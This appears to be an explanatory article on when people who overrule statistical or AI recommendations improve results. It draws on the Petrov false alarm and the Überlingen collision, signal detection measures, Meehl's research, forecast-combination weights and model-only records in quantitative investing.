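# When Human Overrides of Automated Recommendations Help and When They Harm

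## What does it mean for a person to overrule a model?

Many organisations use a statistical model or an AI system to recommend a decision but leave the final decision to a person. A credit officer can grant a loan that the bank's scoring model would refuse, and a judge can detain a defendant whom a risk score rates as safe to release. Researchers studying parole began comparing human judgement with formulas in the 1920s. Legislators now treat the person's power to overrule the model as a safeguard. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. How much protection this gives depends on whether people overrule the model in the right cases, and two well-known incidents support opposite conclusions about whether they do.

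Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker when the satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), and protocol required him to go by the computer readouts. He instead called army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He had some grounds for this, since radar operators had registered no missiles. He also reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The paper tentatively attributes the false alarm to sunlight that high clouds above a Montana missile field reflected into a satellite's infrared sensors. The Soviet Union had brought the satellite network into its command system only that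 year.

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground controllers and tells one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last 43 seconds. At 21:34:49 the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing. The Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The controller, who did not know about TCAS's instructions, repeated his own. At 21:35:24 TCAS issued "increase climb" and the copilot spoke up again. Eight seconds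 later the aircraft collided, and all 71 people died.

The investigators understood why the pilot thought his decision was correct. He probably trusted controllers more than TCAS, and may not have known that the other aircraft would receive the opposite advisory. One paragraph of the aircraft's manual prohibited manoeuvres that went against TCAS advisories, but another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU recommended that pilots follow the advisory whatever the controller says, and international rules now give the advisory priority.

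### Why the two stories do not settle anything

Petrov was right, but in interviews some 30 years later he put the odds at about 50-50. The lack of a radar signal was also weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) notes that ground radar picked up missiles only well after a launch, so in the first minutes it would probably have shown nothing even if the attack were real. An officer who reasoned the same way during a small but real attack would have been wrong. It is also unclear how much Petrov's decision mattered. In the same article, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, argues that the Soviet leadership would have waited for radar confirmation before retaliating.

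The cases people hear about are also unrepresentative, because uneventful ones are rarely written up. A pilot who ignores an advisory and misses the other aircraft by a mile does not become the subject of a long report, and neither does an officer who correctly believes his instruments. Judging a habit of overruling requires these uneventful cases as well as the model-only record, which is the results that would have followed if people had carried out every recommendation unchanged. Experience on the job cannot replace that record. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call clinical experience "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes holds a professional degree and a licence.

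### Terms

A *recommendation* is the action that a model's output indicates in a particular case. An *override* is a human decision that departs from that recommendation, and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that people override.

*Human oversight* is a wider term that covers any arrangement in which a person can monitor, question, stop or reverse an automated system, even if the person hardly ever does so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits it into monitoring, which means noticing that something is wrong, and intervention, which means having the opportunity, ability and resources to do something about it. Either can exist without the other. For example, the Tupolev's copilot noticed the conflict twice, but he had no official function on that flight, and the man with authority had made up his mind.

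*Private information* means facts relevant to the case that the person has and the model does not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) formalize this in *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in the courts. The model's prediction, $f(X)$, uses recorded characteristics $X$, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is $g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ stands for informative things that the data leave out (their examples are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo), and $\varepsilon$ stands for noise, such as a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms or the judge's own fatigue. The judge takes in $U$ and $\varepsilon$ together, and a misleading impression can feel just like an insight that the model lacks. The automated system can also have information that the person lacks. At Überlingen, the two TCAS units were following a joint plan, while the crew and the controller each knew only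 part of the situation.

Overrides also take different forms, and the form affects what researchers can measure. The simplest is reversing a yes-or-no recommendation, as when a judge detains a defendant whose score favours release. If the recommendation was wrong, reversing it must give the right answer.

When a model's output is a number, a person can adjust it a little or a lot, so the size and direction of the changes matter more than how often someone makes them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people forecast the test ranks of 20 students with the help of a statistical model. One group could shift every forecast by up to 10 percentiles, while another could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any figure. Among those who chose to use the model, the published averages imply that the first group changed roughly nine forecasts in ten and the second about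 four in ten. Yet across all 20 forecasts, the two groups differed from the model by similar amounts, averaging about 4.7 and 5.3 percentiles. Investors who regularly make such adjustments to a model's output as part of their process call them overlays.

A veto stops an action without replacing it, so it can prevent a bad payment but cannot produce a good one that the system failed to propose. The AI Act, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the ability to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in one point and the ability to halt the system with a "stop" button in the next. The Überlingen collision shows that the difference between declining an instruction and acting against it can be large. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored all instructions and stayed level at 36,000 feet, the Boeing would have passed about 1,100 feet below them on the descent it actually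 flew. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of their advisory while the Boeing's crew obeyed theirs. The BFU later proposed a rule that a pilot may decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft but must never manoeuvre against it.

### Four possible results

For a yes-or-no recommendation, the model is right or wrong and the person follows or overrules it.

| | Person follows | Person overrules |
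|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | Correct result | Correct recommendation overturned (a "false alarm") |
| **Model wrong** | Error passes (a "miss") | Error caught (a "hit") |

Petrov belongs in the bottom right cell and the Tupolev's crew in the top right. The names in brackets come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is an error by the model, so Petrov's decision to declare the alarm false counts as a hit.

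The override rate includes everything in the right-hand column, so it doesn't separate the two kinds of override. It also leaves out how many errors there were to catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that three reviewers each check 1,000 recommendations and overrule 23 of them.

| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate | Wrong decisions at the end |
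|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 20 | 18 | 5 | 2.3% | 7 |
| Reviewer B | 200 | 16 | 7 | 2.3% | 191 |
| Reviewer C | 20 | 3 | 20 | 2.3% | 37 |

A has a good model and checks it well. B has a poor model and lets nearly everything through. C has the same model as A but almost doubles its errors. All three have an override rate of 2.3%, so a low rate can occur with an excellent model or with a reviewer who has stopped reading, and a high rate is just as ambiguous.

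Counting caught errors alone does not fix this. A test that does so "rewards suspicion", as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. The paper's remedy is to score both rates. Let $H$ be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects and $F$ the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects. Then

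$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first number, $d'$, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones, and zero means no better than chance. The second, $c$, measures the reviewer's general leaning, with negative values for someone inclined to reject.

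*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies these measures to language models that review recommendations, illustrates its scoring with a reviewer that has a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. These rates give a $d'$ of about 2.1, which indicates real skill, and a $c$ of about −1.3, which indicates a strong tendency to reject. This reviewer would catch nearly every error but also reject more than half of the good recommendations. The paper also checks whether the reviewer named the requirement that the recommendation violated, because a generally suspicious reviewer will catch some errors by chance.

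In the invented example, B and C have almost the same $d'$, about 1.0, which means they are about equally good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Yet B's overrides removed a few errors and C's added many, mostly because C was checking a model that seldom erred. So whether overrides help depends on more than the reviewer's skill.

### Person against model, and person after model

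The systematic comparison of human and statistical judgement goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). "Clinical" here means that a person weighs the evidence in their head, and "statistical" means that a formula or table combines it. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. The statistical method did as well as the clinicians or better in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's later account, although Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians because of a statistical error in it.

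In several of these studies, the humans had more information than the model. One study, from 1943, compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude score and a high school record. The counsellors had both of these, plus other test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

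The standard modern review is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis that Grove, Zald and colleagues published in 2000. It found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl had earlier reported that, in an early version covering 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy and 8 favoured the clinician. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was at least roughly that between 50% and 60% correct. They were disappointed to find no obvious feature common to the eight exceptions, since one aim had been to identify areas where clinicians do better. Clinicians had an advantage in most of the studies because they were given extra information.

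This is strong evidence against replacing a decent formula with unaided judgement, but much weaker evidence about overrides. Most people who overrule a model have seen its recommendation first and can accept it whenever they have nothing to add.

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right and a person working alone gets 700. They disagree on 300 cases, of which the model is right on 200 and the person on 100. If the person overrules the model at every disagreement, the final score is 700, the same as without the model. If the person overrules it in only 40 of those cases and is right in 30, the score rises to 820, which is better than either alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. If the person is right in only 10 of the 40, the score falls to 780. The person's solo score is 700 in all three scenarios, so the results differ only because of which disagreements the person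 acts on. The studies that Meehl collected were not designed to measure that choice.

Some clinicians said they used both formulas and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl replied that when a formula predicts success for a dental school applicant and the committee predicts failure, the school still has to admit or reject the applicant. They were right, and somebody must therefore decide which prediction to follow. But even though the formula is more accurate on average, the school need not follow it in every dispute if the committee can recognise the disputes in which it has relevant information that the formula lacks. Whether committees can do this has to be tested, and their confidence alone is poor evidence that they can.

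Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: how well the model predicts, how it compares with people, and what happens when people decide with its advice in front of them. A model can outperform judges when tested on its own and still fail to improve their decisions. For the third question, they compare judges who have the model with judges who do not, which shows whether the advice helped. Finding out whether the judges' overrides helped requires comparing judges who have the model with the model's results alone. The two comparisons can give different answers. In the example above, the person who picked badly still scored 780, better than the 700 they would have scored without the model but worse than the 800 the model would have scored without them.

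## When should overruling a model improve results, in principle?

Paul Meehl's work favoured formulas over clinicians, but he also gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. Suppose an equation uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. His doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the equation, however good its record. It has no term for broken legs, and could hardly have one, because such cases are too rare for anyone to estimate the effect.

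The fact in this example is hard to misread, and it nearly settles the question by itself. It is also rare, which matters because Grove and Meehl suggest that any evidence that regularly helps clinicians beat a formula should be added to the formula. Even impressions can be added as ratings. A scale that Wittman published in 1941 used 30 ratings, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal" or "oral" character, to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. That leaves overrides mostly for facts that are too rare or too strange to be worth including in the formula.

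The usual reply is that people see too many broken-leg exceptions. Meehl himself argued in 1989, with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula do so too often and introduce more errors than they correct.

Bayes' rule shows why this is easy to do. A 90% chance that the professor goes out means odds of 9 to 1. A new fact brings those odds below even only if it is more than nine times as common on nights when he stays in as on nights when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that condition. Suppose instead that he has a cold, and that colds are twice as common on nights when he stays in. The odds fall to 4.5 to 1, or about an 82% chance that he goes out. Someone who reverses the prediction because of the cold is using true and relevant information that the model lacked, but will be wrong about four times in five.

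Grove and Meehl's tally of studies can't show how well people choose when to overrule a model, partly because it excludes comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict and might have skipped the hard cases. The 1928 Illinois parole study gives limited evidence about such choices. Three prison psychiatrists left a sizable fraction of cases undecided. In the rest, they were slightly better than a simple count of favourable factors at predicting success on parole, but much worse at predicting failure.

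### Counting the errors

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong, and a reviewer reverses 60 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones. The reviewer misses 40 errors and creates 90, so the total rises from 100 to 130. The organisation would make fewer mistakes without this reviewer, even though they catch most of the model's errors and leave nine in ten correct recommendations alone. Because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, reversing even a small share of them can add more errors than the reviewer removes.

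In general, let $e$ be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and let $H$ and $F$ again be the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates. Overrides reduce the number of errors when they remove more than they add:

$$eH > (1-e)F, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F < \frac{e}{1-e}\,H.$$

In the example, the reviewer breaks even by wrongly reversing 60 of the 900 correct recommendations, or about 6.7%. The actual rate is 10%.

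Now suppose that the developers improve the model until it errs in only 20 of the 1,000 cases, and that the reviewer still catches 60% of its errors. The reviewer then corrects 12 errors, so overrides reduce the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than 12 of the 980 correct recommendations. The break-even rate falls to 12/980, or about 1.2%.

| | Model wrong in 100 of 1,000 | Model wrong in 20 of 1,000 |
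|---|---|---|
| Errors caught (60%) | 60 | 12 |
| Correct recommendations reversed (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| Errors at the end | 130 | 106 |
| Break-even rate of wrong reversals | 6.7% | 1.2% |

The developers have cut the model's errors by four-fifths, but final errors have fallen by less than a fifth because most of them now come from the reviewer.

Stated as a ratio, the same rule requires the reviewer to reject wrong recommendations more than $(1-e)/e$ times as readily as correct ones, which is nine times for the weaker model and 49 times for the better one. This reviewer's ratio is six, too low for either model. The threshold of nine matches the odds in the professor's case, since a model that is right 90% of the time has 9 to 1 odds of being right before anyone looks at the particular case. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns,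 or cutting scores*, applied this reasoning to psychological tests. A test is efficient only if it yields more correct decisions than a clinician could make from base rates (how common each outcome is) alone.

A reviewer can fail this test despite having skill. The reviewer in the example has a $d'$ of about 1.5, well above chance, but overrides the model on suspicion that is too weak. Signal detection theory usually assumes that the strength of a reviewer's suspicion follows two normal curves of equal spread, one for correct recommendations and one for wrong ones. Under that assumption, if the same reviewer waited for much stronger suspicion before overriding, they could catch about 25 of the weaker model's 100 errors while reversing about 13 correct recommendations. That would leave just under 90 errors, with about 38 overrides instead of 150.

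This remedy gains almost nothing with the better model. The best standard for a reviewer with that $d'$ is so strict that, per 1,000 recommendations, they would override about one and prevent less than one error.

### When one error costs more than the other

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. Suppose that leaving one of the model's errors uncorrected does 10 units of harm and wrongly reversing a correct recommendation does 1. The weaker model alone then causes 1,000 units of harm per 1,000 cases. With the original reviewer, the total is 490, with 400 from the 40 missed errors and 90 from the wrong reversals. The reviewer raises the number of errors by 30% but cuts the harm by about half.

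If a missed error does $r$ times as much harm as a wrong reversal, the break-even rate of wrong reversals is $r$ times what it would be if the two were equally harmful. With $r = 10$, it is about 67% for the weaker model and 12% for the better one. The reviewer is therefore still just worth having after the upgrade, with total harm of 178 units compared with 200 without the reviewer. If a wrong reversal instead does ten times as much harm as a miss, the weaker model's break-even rate is 0.67%.

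Overriding the model in a single case improves the expected result when the chance that the override is right exceeds $1/(1+r)$, where $r$ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. That threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and about 9% when a miss is ten times worse. The original reviewer's overrides were right 60 times in 150, or 40%, which is below the first threshold but well above the second.

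In practice, one kind of mistake often does more harm than the other, so how sure a reviewer should be before overriding a model depends on the direction of the override. Suppose a bank's model approves or holds payments, and letting a fraud through costs the bank ten times as much as delaying a legitimate payment. A reviewer should then hold a payment the model approved if there is at least a 9% chance that it is fraudulent, but release one the model held only if they are at least 91% sure that it is legitimate. A bank that applies the same standard to both will be too strict about holds, too lax about releases, or both.

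Holding extra payments as a precaution helps only if the bank hasn't already built these costs into the model. If the bank tuned the model to hold every payment with more than a 9% chance of fraud, the recommendation already reflects the ten-to-one ratio. A reviewer who then holds more payments without new information about them counts the same cost twice. If the model holds payments only above a 50% chance, the reviewer's caution does help, but the bank could get that benefit more cheaply and consistently by lowering the cut-off.

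### Adjusting a number

When a model's output is a number, the person has to decide how far to move it. Suppose a model forecasts a 10% return on a share and an analyst, working separately, expects 12%. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969; online 2010), J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how to combine two such figures. They used the past errors of two sets of airline passenger forecasts to decide how much weight to give each, and found that the combined forecast could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

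Let $m$ be the model's forecast, $h$ the person's own forecast, and $w$ the weight on the person. The combined forecast is

$$c = (1-w)m + wh = m + w(h-m),$$

so $w$ is the fraction of the distance from the model's figure to the person's that the final figure should travel. As Granger (2001) recalled, the original paper assumed that each forecast was right on average and made the weights add to one, so that the combination would be right on average too.

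Let $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ be the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the model's and the person's errors, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The combined forecast has an expected squared error of

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_m^2 + w^2\sigma_h^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_m^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_h^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h}.$$

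The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* consider a firm that has both an econometric model and forecasts from its regional sales managers. The managers' forecasts should get a positive weight only if $\rho < \sigma_m/\sigma_h$, that is, if the correlation between the model's errors and the managers' errors is below the model's error size divided by the managers'.

Suppose the model's typical error is 1, the person's is 1.5, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The correlation is below the threshold of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so the person's judgment can improve the forecast. The best weight on that judgment is 0.55/2.35, or about 0.23, which reduces the typical error from 1 to about 0.93. The analyst who expects 12% against the model's 10% should therefore settle on roughly 10.5%. In this example any weight up to about 0.47 helps, but an equal average has a typical error of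 about 1.02, slightly worse than the model alone.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the person | Typical error at that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | 0.98 | 1.19 |

So a person who is clearly less accurate than the model can still improve on it if their mistakes are different enough. At a correlation of 0.6, the person adds almost nothing, even though their forecasts are just as accurate as in the other rows.

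The negative weight in the last row is correct. When two forecasts have highly correlated errors and one errs by more, the better forecast tends to lie between the worse one and the truth. The analyst's 12% would then be a reason to forecast about 9.5%. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that when the forecasts are highly correlated and similarly accurate, a small error in the estimated inputs can change such a weight a great deal. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which here means using the model's figure unchanged.

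A fixed weight treats every case alike, but a broken leg matters only in the case where it occurs. Radchenko and colleagues also describe a version, from Gibbs and Vasnev, in which the weight depends on what forecasters know at the time. Suppose the analyst learns that the company has lost its main customer. The model's data don't include this, so its forecast is probably too high by about three times its typical error. If the analyst's own forecast has no such bias, the best weight on it rises from 0.23 to about 0.84. On days without such news, the best weight is still 0.23, and an analyst who used 0.84 would have a typical error about 1.3 times the model's.

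All these figures assume that the error sizes and the correlation are known. With only 20 past cases, the estimated weight in the main example would have a standard error of about 0.14, so it would be hard to distinguish 0.23 from zero or from one-half. Economists call the practical result the *forecast combination puzzle*, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) describes as the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. But the puzzle is a poor reason to average a model's forecast equally with just anyone's. When two forecasts are equally accurate, the best weight is one-half whatever the correlation, as the lecture notes point out, so estimating it can only add noise. When a person's errors are 50% larger than the model's, the best weight on the person's forecast is below one-half.

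The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful. If they are not, the best weights can change a lot, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of this research. If the person's forecasts are consistently too high, the organisation should subtract the bias before weighting them. The lecture notes do this by adding a constant to the regression that estimates the weights.

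### Shared evidence and unknown skill

Errors are often correlated because the person and the model look at the same facts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this shared information "information overlap" and measures it as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person knows. In the paper's model, the benefit of showing people an AI's output is the value of its new information minus a penalty for using it badly. If the penalty exceeds that value, people make worse decisions with the AI than without it.

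This penalty comes from double-counting. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease before testing, and a test result multiplies the odds of disease by four. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a chance of about 31%. A model that has used the test result will report that figure. A doctor who sees the 31%, notices the test result in the file and adjusts for it again arrives at odds of 16:9, or 64%, and may now treat a patient whom the model correctly advised against treating. Before overriding a model because of a fact, a person has to ask whether the model has already used it, as well as whether it is relevant.

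How much double-counting matters depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. When overlap is low, Amin and colleagues find that even people who double-count do better with the AI's output than without it. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes them worse, and only a stronger one makes the combination the best option. When overlap is high, the combination is never best, and the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap. That last result depends on people continuing to double-count however good the AI gets, and they may learn not to.

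Another difficulty is that organisations often know the model's accuracy from tests on past data but have no comparable record for the person. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study the reverse problem, in which a person knows their own accuracy but not the AI's. They ask when some rule for using the AI sometimes does better than ignoring it and never does worse, whatever the AI's true accuracy within the range the person considers possible. For numerical forecasts, one sufficient condition is that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth and that the AI's errors and the person's have zero or negative correlation.

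With positive correlation the window is much narrower. Let $\delta$ be the weakest relationship (covariance) between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ the largest covariance between the two sets of errors. A safe rule that gives the AI's forecast positive weight exists if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times \frac{\text{noise variance in the person's forecast}}{\text{total variance of the person's forecast}}.$$

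The same mathematics applies when the model is the known quantity and the person is the unknown one. The fraction on the right is then the share of noise in the model's forecast. If that share is 40% and $\delta$ is 0.5, the organisation can tolerate an error covariance of up to 0.2. If a better model reduces the share to 10%, the limit falls to 0.05. As in the yes-or-no case, the better the model, the stricter the limit on a reviewer of unproven skill.

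Byun and Wilder also compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social science benchmarks, and found that their errors were positively correlated. Telling the language model to focus on factors others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Guaranteeing that overrides of such models are safe would therefore require fairly strong evidence of the person's accuracy. Overrides may still help on average, because a rule can help in most plausible situations without being safe in all of them.

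### When the person's goals differ from the model's

The person overruling a model and the model's designers often disagree about what counts as a right answer. A patient may turn down the treatment with the best predicted survival because of its side effects. That override may be correct by the patient's values even though it is an error when judged by survival. A loan officer who is paid by the number of loans made may approve applicants whom the bank's model rightly rejects. In both cases the person may already predict outcomes well, so better forecasting would not remove the disagreement.

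When a user makes mistakes, a model that departs from the user's preferences can serve them better than one that shares those preferences exactly. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows this for an algorithm that ranks a set of options and offers a shortlist, from which the user picks according to their own, somewhat unreliable, ranking. In the paper's example, a driver, Alice, chooses among three routes, and only the first has any value to her. Left alone, she picks the first route 90% of the time and mistakes the second for it the other 10%. If her map application offers only the first and third routes, she always chooses correctly, because she never confuses those two. An application that agreed with her full ranking would offer the first and second, and she would still choose wrongly 10% of the time.

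An algorithm that swaps two of the least valuable options makes the user better off than one that shares the user's ranking, because the user is less likely to see a tempting wrong answer next to the right one. Swapping the most valuable option with a lower one makes the user worse off. When only the top option has any value, the best algorithm puts it first and ranks all the others in reverse order. A ranking that differs from the user's also does harm when the user is very unreliable, or when both swapped options are close to the top.

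This model describes shortlists, so it needs some care when applied to overrides. Alice can choose only from what she sees. If the application offers the second and third routes, she cannot choose the first, however good her judgement. A person who can substitute any answer is in a stronger position. The model also defines success by the user's own preferences, without checking them against an outside fact such as a default or a reoffence. In both settings, though, a difference between person and model can help if it makes the model's mistakes easy to recognise, and harm if it hides the best option. The off-switch game, a model of when a machine should let a person shut it down, covers a related conflict from the machine's side.

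People also have more reason to overrule a model when their goals differ from those of the users its designers had in mind, even if it works very well on average. Song and colleagues consider a tool that serves two groups with completely different preferences, one with 99% of the users and the other with 1%. The tool that maximises total welfare follows the majority's preferences and leaves the minority worse off than if they had chosen without it.

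A reviewer's incentives can conflict with the organisation's even when both agree on the facts. Suppose a reviewer expects 100 times as much blame for missing an error as for reversing a correct recommendation. By the rule for single cases, the reviewer gains from overriding whenever the chance that the model is wrong exceeds about 1%. If a missed error harms the organisation only ten times as much as a mistaken reversal, the organisation gains from an override only when that chance exceeds about 9%. Between 1% and 9%, the reviewer therefore has reason to make overrides that harm the organisation on average.

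### The conditions for useful overrides

To improve on a model, a person first needs information that the model lacks. An organisation can test for this by regressing the model's past errors on the gap between the person's forecast and the model's. If both forecasts are right on average, the slope estimates the best weight to give the person's forecast when combining the two. A slope near zero suggests that the person usually adds nothing. The person may still improve results in a few "broken-leg" cases, where they know a decisive fact that the model lacks, but these can be too rare to affect the slope much.

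The person must also be able to tell which cases the information bears on. Someone who can't may override the model because of something like the professor's cold. The evidence for this ability is how often the person's overrides turn out to be right, which can be checked only if somebody can see what the rejected recommendation would have led to. Even a skilled person needs incentives that reflect the harm errors do to the organisation closely enough to apply the right standard of proof. Somebody also has to decide how serious each kind of error is, and past cases can't settle that because it is a judgement about what matters.

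These conditions have to hold for the model currently in use. If missed errors and wrong reversals do equal harm, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly reverses 5% of correct recommendations removes a net 15 errors per 1,000 cases from a model with a 10% error rate. If an update lowers the model's error rate to 2%, the same reviewer, with the same catch and reversal rates, adds a net 37 errors per 1,000 cases.

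## Has human judgement added value to quantitative investing?

Investing is one of the few fields where an organisation can see what a rejected recommendation would have led to. If a manager refuses to buy a share that the model picked, the share still trades the next day, and its price shows what the refusal gained or cost. A fund can therefore compare its actual results with what the model alone would have earned. Banks and courts cannot make the same comparison because of a problem called *selective labels*. A lender who turns down an applicant, for example, never learns whether that person would have repaid. But few funds have published such a comparison, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and rougher comparisons between groups of investors.

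### Where people intervene

*Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas, 2008), a study for the CFA Institute Research Foundation, divides a model-driven investment process into three parts. An input system supplies data and rules. A forecasting engine turns these into predictions of prices, returns and risk. A portfolio construction engine sets how much of each share to hold. It may use an optimiser, which searches for the best trade-off between expected return and risk, or a simpler rule, such as ranking shares by forecast and buying a fixed fraction from the top.

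People can intervene in all three parts. They can correct a wrong figure in the data, or enter an opinion as a Bayesian prior, a starting estimate that the model revises using the evidence. They can replace the model's forecast with their own or average the two. At the last stage, they can tighten a risk limit or cancel a trade before it reaches the market. Changing one forecast can alter many holdings, because an optimiser will adjust the others to keep the risk in balance, whereas cancelling one trade changes only one holding.

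The managers whom Fabozzi and colleagues interviewed distinguished overlays from a more limited review, the *sanity check*. With an overlay, analysts might read every company's accounts and raise or lower its forecast. With a sanity check, somebody reviews the list of trades and removes one if the numbers make no sense or if the company is in the news for a reason not yet reflected in the model. One head of quantitative equity described the firm's decisions as 95% model-driven, with a sanity check on the trader's list. Some firms had partly automated the check with software that scans the news and flags companies.

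A check can do harm, although in fewer ways than an overlay can. One participant called checks harmless because they leave the forecast alone, but pulling a trade still changes what the fund owns. A reviewer who pulls every share with bad headlines will lose money if those shares recover. However, the reviewer can't enlarge a position or add a share that the model rates poorly, and usually needs a reason that a colleague can verify, such as a misplaced decimal point or a takeover bid.

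### Keeping a model-only record

To keep a model-only record, a firm saves every recommendation before anyone changes it and tracks a paper portfolio that carries them all out. Let $w_i^m$ be the share of the fund that the model would put into asset $i$, $w_i^a$ the share that the fund actually puts there, and $r_i$ the asset's return, with cash counted as one of the assets. The overrides' contribution to the fund's return is

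$$V = \sum_i (w_i^a - w_i^m)\,r_i - k,$$

where $k$ is any extra trading cost that the overrides cause.

Suppose a model recommends putting $20 million into each of five shares. The manager refuses to buy share B because its auditor has just resigned, and leaves that money in cash. The manager also prefers A to D and moves $10 million from one to the other. Ignoring trading costs, the next three months turn out like this:

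| | Model's holding ($m) | Actual holding ($m) | Return | Model-only gain ($m) | Actual gain ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | +10% | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | −15% | −3.0 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 20 | +5% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| D | 20 | 10 | +20% | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cash | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** | | **+4.0** | **+6.0** |

The overrides added a net $2 million. Refusing B as a sanity check saved $3 million, while moving money from D to A on a hunch cost $1 million. A firm that looked only at the total might decide to keep making both kinds of override.

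The record also depends on the firm's rule for B's money. Spreading it evenly over the other four shares would have earned another $1.75 million, so holding cash was a separate decision with its own cost. The firm has to subtract realistic trading costs from the paper portfolio's return, and a large fund has to allow for how much its own purchases would have pushed prices up.

Whicheloe (2023), in *The Impact of Fully Committing to Behavioural Recommendations*, describes a system in use at Man GLG, part of the investment firm Man Group. The managers there pick shares themselves, and a quantitative team recommends changes to their habits. The team then measures how closely each manager complies, and compares actual profits with a simulation of full compliance. The simulation only works if the advice is exact enough for a computer to carry out. For example, "Hold your winners longer" needs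 a rule for how much longer and for what happens to the rest of the portfolio meanwhile. In the first of two examples, the team also resets the simulation to match actual profits on the day the advice begins, so that the past data used to form the advice can't count in its favour.

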